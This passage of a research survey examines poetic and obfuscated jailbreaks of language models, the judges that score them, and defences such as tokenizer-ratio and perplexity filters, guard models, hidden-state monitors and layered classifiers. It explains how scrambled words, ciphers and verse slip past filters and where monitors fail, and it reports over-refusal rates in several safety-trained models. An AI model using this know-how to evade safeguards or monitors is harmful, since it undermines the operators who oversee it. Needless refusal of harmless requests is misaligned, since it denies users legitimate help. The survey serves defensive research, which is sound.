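For both verse and prose, attention to the harmful instruction was the most useful feature for predicting whether the answer would be safe. More attention to figurative language went with safer answers to verse but riskier answers to prose. Because overall prediction accuracy was only about 66%, these patterns need further study before they can be treated as findings.

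Researchers also disagree about whether attention explains behaviour at all. In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that attention does carry useful information if one considers only realistic alternative weights. In either case, a probe shows only a correlation. As a stronger test, Sorokoletova and colleagues propose that future work look for a direction in the hidden states that corresponds to verse and weaken it while the model runs. If Qwen then refused more of the harmful poems, its way of processing verse would be part of the reason it had answered them.

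All these results come from one fairly small model with its thinking mode off. The researchers expect other models to work similarly but did not test any. They also did not measure how often a model that thinks first would restore the missing vocabulary, as it might with an anagram.

### What an "unsafe" label means

The gap between verse and prose also depends on the judges. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge* (2026) compared automatic judges with human labels for 596 answers. It measured precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but a recall of 0.06 to 0.65.

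These figures determine how far a reported rate is from the truth:

reported rate = true rate × recall / precision

If 40 of 100 answers were harmful and the judges performed as they did in that study, the classifier would label about 47 as harmful, and the general models would label from about 3 to about 32. The choice of judge could therefore make the same system look dangerous or almost perfectly safe.

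*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger audit of answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. An automatic judge first flagged answers as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these on a five-point scale and found only 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. On a balanced selection, where guessing would be right half the time, four other judges did only slightly better.

The audit probably makes judges look worse than they are in normal use. People rated only answers that a judge had already flagged, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Some attacks also produced up to 10,000 answers per request, and searching through that many for one the judge flags turns up the judge's mistakes as well as real failures. Still, for some types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and disagreed with people, so agreement between judges is not enough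 to show that they are right. The three judges in the verse study could have shared a mistake in the same way.

Could such mistakes have produced the gap between verse and prose? If the judges detect the same share t of harmful answers and wrongly flag the same share f of harmless ones in both forms, then

measured gap = (t − f) × true gap

If the judges made errors at the same rates on verse and prose, the gap would look smaller than it is, since t − f cannot be more than 1. They would have to make more mistakes on one form than on the other to create a false gap. For example, if 10% of the answers to each form were harmful and the judges detected 90% of those, the published rates would require them to have flagged about 42% of the harmless answers to verse but less than 2% of the harmless answers to prose.

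A difference that large seems unlikely, especially because Sorokoletova and colleagues had people validate all the outputs. A smaller difference is quite possible, because an answer that discusses a sinister poem may sound harmful without giving any help. The researchers say they calculated how often the judges agreed, but they do not give the figure or say how often people overruled the judges, so the size of the result is less certain than its direction.

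An answer correctly labelled as harmful may still be useless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people rated whether the model was willing to comply, not whether its instructions would work. Answers rated at or above the middle of the scale counted as harmful, which included partial help with significant caveats. For example, if a model forbidden to explain how to bake bread replied to a poem with a confident recipe that left out the flour, the rater would record full compliance. The same paper cites earlier research that found many supposed jailbreaks were invented or had no practical use.

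The Icaro study of November 2025 defined unsafe answers more narrowly. According to eWeek's *AI's Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* (2025), the study counted an answer as unsafe if it gave actionable instructions, technical details that would enable harm, or any substantive guidance. This excludes answers that merely sound willing, but a judge still has to know the subject to tell substantive guidance from nonsense.

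How much this matters depends on the type of harm. For hate speech, which that study also tested, the text itself is the harm, so an answer that complies is usually harmful. For technical instructions, the danger depends on whether they are correct and complete, and on whether the person could easily have found them elsewhere. A model that misreads a metaphor may also give accurate instructions for something else. A single unsafe rate combines all these cases. It measures how often the model failed to refuse, but a subject specialist would have to read the answers to estimate how much they would help someone.

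### Replications, newer models and developers' replies

The most recent results for verse and similar styles come from the same researchers. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) reports an attack success rate across 31 leading models of 3.84% for harmful requests in their original form and 55.75% for stylistic rewritings. The problem was therefore still present five months after the first study. But six of the eight authors also worked on the Qwen3-14B study, and both projects took their requests from AILuminate. Any flaw in how the group rewrites requests or judges responses could affect all its results. No unconnected group appears to have published a replication of the verse result.

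Queiroz (2025) wrote the only paper on verse from outside the original research team, *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*. It reports no tests of its own, in Portuguese or any other language. Queiroz accepts that the effect exists, but objects that the original study treated poetry as one thing, without separating metre, rhyme and other devices. The study therefore could not show whether verse itself mattered or only its complexity or novelty. He also criticises its use of language models both to write poems and to judge answers. Because the researchers withheld their poems for safety reasons, others cannot easily check the work.

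The Qwen3-14B study addresses the objection about devices, at least in outline. It only partly answers the one about judges, by adding human checks, and it does not provide independent replication. Queiroz also notes that the effect of metre is hard to measure. In Portuguese, the same line can have nine or ten syllables depending on how a reader joins neighbouring vowels, so two researchers could disagree about a poem's metre. Nobody yet knows whether the results for English and Italian hold for Portuguese, whose roughly 260 million speakers have strong traditions of sung and improvised verse.

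The broader claim that style affects refusal has better independent evidence. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), which appeared five months before the first Icaro study, covers 36 models and seven collections of harmful requests. Nearly all the models gave unsafe answers more often when the requests included stylistic features unrelated to the harm, such as asking for the answer as a list. Asking for a list doesn't hide anything, so missing vocabulary can't fully explain these failures. The paper provides no evidence about verse specifically.

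The same researchers found that training a model on a particular style made it more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style. Adding a few safety examples in the same style reduced the problem, and in tests on three models this protected safety better than the other methods they tried. These results fit the view that refusal depends on the range of wording in the safety examples. They suggest that a developer could improve refusal of harmful verse by including examples of it in safety training, preferably with harmless verse that the model should answer, so that it doesn't learn to refuse poems in general.

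Developers have said little publicly about poetry. Before publishing, the Icaro researchers contacted all the companies whose models they had tested, and eWeek reports that only Anthropic replied, saying it was reviewing the findings. Meta declined to comment. After publication, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice-president of responsibility, described the company's safety measures as multi-layered and said it was updating its filters "to look past the artistic nature of content to spot and address harmful intent".

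This is the right aim, but Google DeepMind gave no figures showing whether the update worked or how many harmless poems the new filters block. The April 2026 results don't show whether it worked either, because an average over 31 models could stay high even if one company had largely fixed the problem.

Companies told The Indian Express, which covered the later tests on 31 systems, that they monitor activity and ban accounts that break the rules. Monitoring could catch a person who sends many harmful requests in verse, even if the model answers some of them. Experts quoted in the article doubted how well it works, given the volume of activity and the companies' reluctance to bar legitimate users. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the Icaro researchers, told the newspaper that poetry was just one style that can get past safeguards. If he is right, a filter that recognised only poems would solve a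 small part of the problem.

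## Detecting disguised text before the model answers

An operator can check a message for signs of disguise before it reaches the model. Some detectors measure how unusual the text is without interpreting it. Others restore the normal spelling and check the result. Guard models are meant to classify the text as written, based on its meaning.

### Characters per token

Because tokenizers cut rare strings into pieces, enciphered text usually takes more tokens than normal text of the same length. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, detect such text by dividing its number of characters by its number of tokens. In their example, GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts a 613-character English passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. When they replaced every letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the passage took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

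The filter flags any text below a threshold, which is 2.92 for GPT-4o's tokenizer. A model has to tokenize every message anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

The researchers tested the filter on about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets. They encoded each prompt in five ways: as binary digits, in Base64 (a standard way of writing data in printable characters), with the three-place letter shift, backwards, and with digits replacing some letters. Together with the originals, this made about 120,000 prompts, which they ran through the tokenizers of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The filter sorted between 99.7% and 99.9% of them correctly, depending on the tokenizer. The lowest accuracy for any encoding was 99.1%, for reversed text with Gemma's tokenizer.

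These scores also suggest that, with GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter wrongly flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. Its accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings when the researchers compared each with the original prompts. The filter would be unlikely to miss the same number of texts in four such different encodings, so nearly all the errors were probably ordinary prompts that fell below the threshold. Ordinary prompts made up half the texts in each comparison, so an overall error rate of 0.4% corresponds to about 0.8% of them.

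Averaging characters per token over a whole message can miss a short disguised passage. If a message has 100 tokens of normal text at 4.8 characters each and ten enciphered tokens at 2.1, the average is still 4.55. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore also slide a short window, such as five tokens, along the message and apply the threshold at each position. They report that the measure works on texts as short as about three tokens, but a short window can also flag ordinary English. If a tokenizer gives one token to each word and to the question mark, "Is it an ant?" has 13 characters in five tokens, or 2.6 characters per token, so the quiz assistant would block it.

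The test did not include light scrambling, or any anagrams other than reversed text. Thoroughly scrambling every word of a long message would probably lower the ratio of characters to tokens enough for the filter to detect it, as reversal did, but scrambling one word may not. "Is the answer silent?" has 21 characters and, with one token per word and one for the question mark, five tokens, or 4.2 characters per token. If "silent" is scrambled to "slient" and the tokenizer splits it into three pieces, the ratio falls to 3.0, which is still above the threshold. A window of the last five tokens also averages 3.0.

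*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models handle damaged text, says that shuffling a word's inner letters roughly preserves the number of tokens. Shuffling also keeps the number of characters the same, so the ratio of characters to tokens would hardly change. That may not hold for every word, because scrambling can split a single token into several. Replacing "silent" with "listen" leaves the ratio at 4.2, and verse also has a normal ratio.

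### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as though the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity filter flags texts above a threshold.

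*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports an early test of a perplexity filter against strings that a program had optimised to make models misbehave, which often look like gibberish. The filter caught all of these strings, whether it measured the whole prompt or windows of ten tokens. It let through every harmful request without such a string, and it rejected about one in ten ordinary requests from another dataset. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise reports good results on unreadable attacks and poor results on readable ones. It also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity.

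Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two measures using three small models with 0.27 to 1.7 billion parameters. Perplexity alone did not clearly separate ordinary from encoded prompts, but adding characters per token did. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict. A random series of zeros and ones has a perplexity of only about 2 when each digit is a separate token, even though it is obviously not English.

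Fluent requests are a more serious problem for perplexity filters. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a filter on jailbreak prompts in ordinary language, and it flagged none of them in 3,000 records. Those records cover only 100 distinct prompts, each scored for six models at five thresholds. Even so, a filter that caught 5% of such prompts would have had a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of the 100. Verse may be somewhat less predictable than prose, but a threshold strict enough to catch it would also block many harmless poems.

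### Restoring the text

An operator can also undo the disguise and give the restored text to a keyword filter or guard model. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations* (2025) lists simple steps, such as replacing substituted symbols, decoding Base64 and removing separators between letters. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a filter that decodes Base64 before classifying a message, because encoded requests otherwise look much like harmless ones to the classifier. The filter does not treat encoding alone as proof of an attack, since legitimate prompts can contain the same patterns.

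Detecting scrambled words requires a program that can guess the intended word. Programs can do this with letter signatures or edit distance, and researchers have also used neural networks for at least ten years. *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* (2016) describes a network that represents a word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them. "Slient" and "silent" therefore have the same representation, and the network uses the context to choose a word. It restored 98.96% of words correctly when only the inner letters were jumbled, and a version for fully jumbled words restored 96.79%.

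These scores are high for single words, but errors add up over a message. If errors were independent, the network would restore every word of a 20-word sentence about 81% of the time with inner letters jumbled (0.9896²⁰) and 52% with all letters jumbled (0.9679²⁰). Some mistakes only changed a capital letter, as in "Once" and "once", but others changed the meaning, such as confusing "trail" with "trial" or "quiet" with "quite".

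*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) put a similar network in front of a text classifier and considered three ways to handle a word that the network does not recognize: leaving it unchanged, replacing it with a neutral word such as "a", or passing it to a second network trained on more general text. For the quiz operator, an unchanged "slient" still gets past the word list, and replacing it with "a" removes the evidence that the filter needed. The second network might recover "silent", but it can also return the wrong word.

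*Context-Sensitive Malicious Spelling Error Correction* (2019) tested spelling correction on spam. The researchers misspelled words that suggest spam, writing "fmoney" for "money", for example, and a spam detector's accuracy dropped sharply. Using context to correct the misspellings restored the accuracy. Spam is a favourable case because the rest of the message usually provides many clues to the misspelled word.

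Restoration can also introduce an alarming word that the sender never meant. "Slient" is one edit from both "silent" and "client". A restorer that always chose "silent" would raise a false alarm on "My slient wants a refund", while one that always chose "client" would let the quiz player through. Surnames, product codes and variable names carry a similar risk because a restorer may treat them as misspelled words.

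A sensible precaution is to use the restored text only for checking and send the original to the model. The operator can check both versions, so that a bad restoration does not hide something visible in the original. But this gives a harmless message two chances to be flagged, so if each check had an independent false positive rate of 1%, the combined rate would be about 2%. Restoration does not help when the disguise is a metaphor or an anagram that is already a real word, such as "listen" for "silent".

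### How a guard model classifies a message

Guard models don't need a separate restoration step if they can understand the disguised text themselves. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, describe a family of guards from the Chinese company Ant Group for detecting attacks on AI agents, which are models that can act by running code or using other tools. Its fast mode works as follows:

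1. A program puts the message between tags that mark it as untrusted, so that the guard examines any instructions in it instead of following them.
2. A language model with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters processes the tagged message once.
3. The hidden state at the last token goes to five small networks, one for each type of risk, such as prompt injection or stealing information.
4. Each network returns a score from 0 to 1, and the guard flags the message if any score is above 0.5.

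If e is the hidden state, each small network calculates

z = W₂ × ReLU(norm(W₁e + b₁)) + b₂

W₁ and b₁ reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers, which "norm" puts on a common scale. ReLU changes the negative ones to zero, and W₂ and b₂ combine the rest into two numbers, one for "safe" and one for "risky". The program calculates the score from these two numbers. The process takes 45 to 57 milliseconds on one data-centre graphics processor. A slower mode, in which the guard writes an analysis before its verdict, takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds.

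A guard has to recover disguised words too, and it may be worse at this than the main model. The ten other guards that Li and colleagues tested have between 0.2 and 8 billion parameters, and smaller versions of a model usually did worse on words split into single letters. A guard in fast mode also cannot work out an anagram in writing, which the main model can do while thinking. The guard may therefore let "tnelis" through as a meaningless string that the main model may solve.

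A powerful guard model can still miss attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations in which a jailbreak had worked on their much smaller Italian model. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the conversations as jailbreak attempts, and 78.0% when its instructions included a list of jailbreak techniques. With the list, it caught 13 attempts it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Because every conversation contained an attack, the test could not show whether the list also increased false positives.

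Ordinary typing errors seem to have little effect on guards. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that typos and rewording changed the verdicts of general guards at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a control condition did. These results may not apply to thorough scrambling, which changes a word much more than a typical typo does.

Indirect wording is harder to detect. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that the guard of the same name missed some requests with no explicitly harmful words and others inside long fictional stories. It also reports errors in the test labels, including one that marked the business metaphor "wipe out the competition" as harmful, so a guard that classified the phrase correctly would have been scored as wrong.

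### Training guards on harmless unusual text

A guard trained only on attacks in unusual text and harmless requests in plain text could learn to flag anything unusual. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by having 74 language models write pairs of examples with similar surface features, one risky and one harmless. The harmless examples include a request to decode "Hello World" from Base64, a question about nearby restaurants written without spaces, and a query about order number "A7B3D".

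The pairing discourages the word-based shortcuts described in *The Autonomy Tax*. If Base64 appears equally often in risky and harmless examples, the guard cannot lower its training loss by detecting Base64 alone and has to use something else, ideally the request inside. In practice, the balance was not exact. The training set for the prompt injection network had 106,265 risky examples and 88,400 harmless ones from such pairs, plus plainly harmless texts and examples of other risks.

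*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard designed to detect requests for unsafe help without treating a sensitive word as sufficient evidence of harm. The guard returns scores for several categories, and the application determines how to use them.

Paired training did not eliminate false positives. The fast version of the largest SingGuard model had a recall of 98.73% and a precision of 94.10% on its developers' own test set, which contained 29,474 risky and 33,957 harmless messages. These figures imply that it flagged about 5.4% of the harmless ones. On a set that the team adapted from other researchers' data, the same calculation gives about 37%. Many of the harmless messages in these tests probably resemble attacks, so the rate for everyday messages should be lower, but harmless requests that look suspicious could be flagged at rates like these.

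Li and colleagues also added their small networks to Llama Guard 3 without changing the model itself. Recall rose from 52.51% to 94.10%, so Llama Guard's hidden states already contained much of the information needed to detect these attacks. However, the published scores imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 2.3% to 23%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original Llama Guard, which was built to detect harmful content, not attacks on agents.

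Tests of guards often include disguises that the guards were trained on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guard for obfuscated text, was trained on eight ways of altering a message and tested on eight, five of which were the same. The three new ones were lower case, upper case and informal rewriting, which are much milder changes than an anagram. SingGuard's training covers nine kinds of encoded or structurally altered text, but none specifically rearranges the letters of a word. The results for either guard therefore provide little evidence about how well it would recognise scrambled words such as "slient" or "tnelis".

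### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a low false positive rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an assistant receives a million messages, of which 100 contain a disguised request that it should refuse. A detector with a recall of 95% catches 95 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,900 messages, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct.

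In general, if p is the share of messages with a disguised attack, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

The table applies this to the same detector with different shares of attacks.

| Attacks per million messages | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 833,333 (five in six) | 791,667 | 1,667 | 99.8% |
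| 10,000 (one in 100) | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49.0% |
| 100 (one in 10,000) | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In Zychlinski and Kainan's test, about five in six prompts were encoded, as in the first row, so the high overall accuracy is a poor guide to how the filter would perform on ordinary traffic. The estimated 0.8% false positive rate is not affected. For half the alarms in the last row to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one ordinary message in 10,500.

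A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, about 90 of the 95 true alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones would remain. Errors are rarely independent, since harmless Base64 text may look suspicious to both detectors. The second check can be slower and more thorough because it runs only on the few messages the first one flags. On one processor, SingGuard's written analysis, at 7.2 seconds per message, would take about 20 hours for the 10,094 alarms, compared with 83 days for all million messages.

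Giarrusso and colleagues consider false positives less serious than missed attacks because a false positive only blocks a harmless prompt. That is reasonable when a missed attack could do great damage and the two errors are about equally common. Here, however, the operator would block about 105 harmless messages for every attack caught. Few people would accept that ratio to protect a quiz answer, though more might accept it to stop a request that could help someone build a weapon.

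### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms mostly affect people whose normal messages look unusual. Someone asking for help with a crossword may type several anagrams in a row. A programmer may paste Base64, code or long web addresses, all of which can trigger statistical filters. Dyslexic writers may misspell words in ways that look like deliberate disguises, and a restorer may then replace a word with one the writer did not intend. No developer of these detectors appears to have published a false positive rate for dyslexic writers.

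An average false-alarm rate of 1% can hide large differences between users. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of most people's messages but 5% of one writer's. If they each send 20 messages a day, most people would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm that day, and the writer would have a 64% chance. After a few days, the writer might reasonably conclude that the assistant doesn't work.

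Text in other languages can also look suspicious to a filter designed for English. Chinese and Arabic have so few characters per token that Zychlinski and Kainan's measure cannot reliably separate them from encoded English. They therefore add GPT-2's older, mainly English tokenizer. It splits the three-character Chinese greeting "你好吗" into six tokens, each of which decodes to at least one character, so the decoded pieces contain more characters than the original text. English text does not gain characters this way, so the filter can recognise and exempt text that does.

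The exemption leaves disguised Chinese or Arabic unchecked, a case the researchers chose not to study. The exemption would not help with Swahili, which uses Latin letters. A tokenizer with few Swahili words in its vocabulary may cut them into short pieces, and the filter could then wrongly flag the text as a cipher.

The language and wording of a text can also change a guard model's verdict. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, translation had a larger effect than rewording on every guard whose verdicts changed at all. Tone also affected some small guards. Polite, wordy phrasing lowered one model's false positive rate by 4.8 points and raised another's by 3.0, so the same phrasing could help or harm a user depending on which guard the operator chose.

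An operator can reduce the harm from false alarms by not blocking every flagged request. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, converts disguised computer commands into a normal form and prompts the user to approve doubtful ones. The approval step works when someone else has hidden the instructions in a web page or document, but a user who is the attacker would approve the command.

The quiz assistant could instead ask the player to rephrase a suspicious message in plain words. Someone who typed "slient" by accident would lose a few seconds, but someone who scrambled the word on purpose would have to send "silent", which the keyword filter could catch.

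## Checking the meaning and the answer

If a disguised question gets past every check on the player's message, the operator can still check the reply. A model that has worked out "tnelis" will probably answer in ordinary English, for example "Yes, today's answer is silent". The one-word list then catches the reply even though it missed the question, because the model has already solved the anagram.

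### Reading the answer

The operator can also have a guard model read the replies. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) cites an independent evaluation in which a guard that read only prompts missed a large fraction of disguised attacks. Detection improved substantially when the guard also read the replies, but the guard could not start checking a reply until the model had finished writing it. At 50 tokens a second, a 400-token reply takes eight seconds to write, and the user would see nothing until the check was over.

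A checker that reads the reply as the model writes it avoids most of this delay. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Anthropic. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. The user keeps whatever appeared before that point, so the surrounding software has to stop the reply immediately. During testing, a flaw in that software let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the checker had flagged a reply, which at first made one attack look like a complete success.

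Some replies, such as "Yes, well guessed", reveal information only when read with the question. A model might also disguise its answer in a form that a checker can't interpret without the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first, then the prompt and reply together as the model writes. The classifier can identify what "Yes" refers to if it can interpret the question.

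Disguising the answer also tends to make it worse. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4 difficult multiple-choice science questions under two disguises that covered both the request and the reply. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and to 49% with the second. Since guessing would score 25%, the first disguise removed most of the model's advantage over chance and the second about half. An operator can't rely on this drop, because somebody may find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

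A check on a single exchange also can't detect harm that arises only when someone combines several innocent-looking answers.

### Watching hidden states while the model writes

TrajGuard, which Liu and colleagues published in April 2026, looks for signs of a harmful answer in the model's hidden states. It works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the researchers run 8,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful instructions through the model. In each of eight layers, they reduce the hidden states to 64 numbers and calculate the centre and spread of each group.
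2. While the model writes, the program measures how far each new hidden state is from the two centres.
3. It subtracts the distance to the harmful centre from the distance to the harmless one. A positive result means that the state is closer to the harmful group.
4. It smooths this score over the last eight tokens, averages it across the layers and blends it with the previous score.
5. If the score stays above a threshold for three tokens in a row, the program pauses the reply and has a judge read the question and the partial answer. By default, the judge is the same model with different instructions.
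6. A verdict of "unsafe" ends the reply. A verdict of "safe" resets the score, and the model continues.

The distance takes account of how widely each group is spread:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the reduced hidden state, μ is the group's centre and Σ describes the group's spread in every direction. If the state is a single number, the formula gives its difference from the average divided by the standard deviation. Suppose harmless states average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful states average 8 with a standard deviation of 2. A state of 6 is then four standard deviations from the harmless average and one from the harmful average, so its score is 4 − 1 = 3.

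The blending in step 4 gives the old score a weight of 0.8 and the new one a weight of 0.2. If the underlying score jumps from 0 to a steady new value, the blended score reaches 20% of that value after one token, 67% after five and 89% after ten. A brief spike therefore has little effect, but detection is slower.

Liu and colleagues tested TrajGuard on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests and 12 known attack methods. The method closest to anagrams used ciphers. The table averages the published attack success rates over the four models. The delays are for Vicuna only.

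| Defence | Success rate, all 12 methods | Success rate, ciphers | Added delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 29% | none |
| Llama Guard 3, reading the prompt | 23% | 29% | 38.5 ms |
| Qwen3Guard, reading the prompt | 8% | 19% | 42.8 ms |
| TrajGuard | 5% | 14% | 5.2 ms |

The researchers describe this as an average defence rate of 95%. About 35% of the attempts failed with no defence, so a fairer summary is that TrajGuard reduced successful attacks by roughly 92%. For ciphers the reduction was only about half. Llama Guard 3 made no difference to the ciphers, which it couldn't decode. Neither guard model checked the replies, so the experiment does not show that checking hidden states works better than checking the text of the reply.

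For most of the attack methods, TrajGuard stopped the reply after an average of 18 to 33 tokens, roughly one or two sentences. It took longest on one method, at about 86 tokens. The test replies were limited to around 128 tokens, so the results provide little evidence of how it handles a long answer that becomes harmful only near the end.

False positives depended heavily on the judge. Without TrajGuard, Vicuna refused 37% of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. TrajGuard added 1.5 percentage points, or about four questions. It called the judge 0.47 times per question on this set, so the judge dismissed many of the alarms that TrajGuard raised from the hidden states. Without the judge, false positives rose by 18.4 points. TrajGuard wrongly stopped none of 200 ordinary instructions, but a true error rate of 1.5% would still give that result about one time in 20.

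It is uncertain whether the method would work on a new disguise. The two reference groups came from plain instructions, and the jailbreaks that the researchers used to choose layers shared no templates with those in the test. This is some evidence that the signal does not depend on one wording. But all 12 attack methods were already known, and nobody designed an attack to evade TrajGuard. Liu and colleagues accept that an attacker with full access to the model and the defence might evade it, and that new attacks or specialised subjects may require fresh reference data. When they used a judge trained on other examples of ciphers, the success rate of cipher attacks fell from 14% to about 7%, which is useful against a disguise the developer already knows.

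An operator who rents a commercial model can't normally see its hidden states, so only the developer could add this kind of monitoring. Anthropic has built a similar system, described below, for its own models.

### Training refusal to follow meaning

A developer can also train the model, or the classifiers around it, to respond to the same meaning in many forms. Klerings and colleagues showed that doing this with grammar helps. Sharma and colleagues applied the idea to Anthropic's classifiers. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a model write questions and answers for each kind. They then translated and paraphrased these examples.

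The permitted list is as important as the restricted one. It includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications, which share vocabulary with requests about dangerous chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider such permitted categories essential for limiting over-refusal.

Xue and colleagues repeated their experiment with refusal triggers on a version of Qwen2.5 altered to refuse less:

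| Harmless examples used in training | Harmless but alarming questions refused | Database questions refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 10.4% | 0% | 87.9% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 99.6% | 74.1% | 0.3% |
| 248 examples matched to the triggers | 51.6% | 0.8% | 3.6% |

The matched examples nearly eliminated refusals of database questions and halved refusals of alarming-sounding ones. But the model also failed to refuse about one harmful request in 28, compared with one in 330. The result shows that the choice of harmless examples can matter more than their number. The experiment didn't include scrambled words, so it doesn't show how the trained model would handle them.

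Another approach is to train the model to reason about a written policy before it answers, which OpenAI calls deliberative alignment. For a disguised question, the reasoning might go like this:

1. State in plain words what the message asks for.
2. Find the part of the policy that applies.
3. Decide whether the policy allows an answer, and how much detail.
4. Write the answer or the refusal.

Like other thinking before the reply, the first step can restore the normal spelling of an anagram. It should also help with questions that only sound alarming, such as how to choke an opponent in judo, which the model can recognize as a question about sport. But more reasoning doesn't always reduce over-refusal. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card, alignment and safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99.78% on a test of harmful requests. It refused 0.23% of harmless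 requests on sensitive topics, compared with 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it refused more of them when allowed to think for longer. A model that thinks for longer may have more opportunity to imagine a harmful use.

### How developers combine the layers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a layered system, though it covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that checked prompts and replies with separate classifiers. They invited 405 people, with rewards of up to $15,000, to find one method that would get past it and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

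That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it automatically. The guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and computation rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of human testing were on the prototype, while the 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on the later version, so one cannot simply combine the two results.

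Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost by using a cheap check to decide which exchanges need an expensive one:

1. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads the hidden states of the main model as it processes the exchange.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier based on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. This happened for about 5.5% of traffic.
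3. The system combines the two scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the total is too high.

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the classifier outweighs the probe. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model has already calculated the hidden states. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a separate 4-billion-parameter model would take about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

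Training such a probe is harder than it sounds, because the label applies to the whole exchange. Imagine two replies that both begin "Today's answer is", after which one continues "silent" and the other "a secret". Ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although the opening gives nothing away. The researchers average the score over 16 tokens and then weight each position t by

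wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₖ)

where zₜ is the averaged score at that position and the sum covers all positions. If three positions score −3, −3 and 4, the last gets 99.8% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on the part of the reply where the probe sees the strongest evidence of harm. If that reply is actually harmless, the same weighting makes the false alarm very costly, which discourages the probe from repeating it.

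Human testers attacked four versions of the system. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight test questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Computing cost, relative to separate classifiers | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
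| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost is clearly lower. If the separate classifiers cost about as much as those of Sharma and colleagues, the final version would add less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

The improvement in security is less certain. If the final version had been as easy to break as the first, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The guarded models also differed between tests, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards during testing. Together, the three newer versions look safer than the separate classifiers, but the numbers are too small to rank the three against each other.

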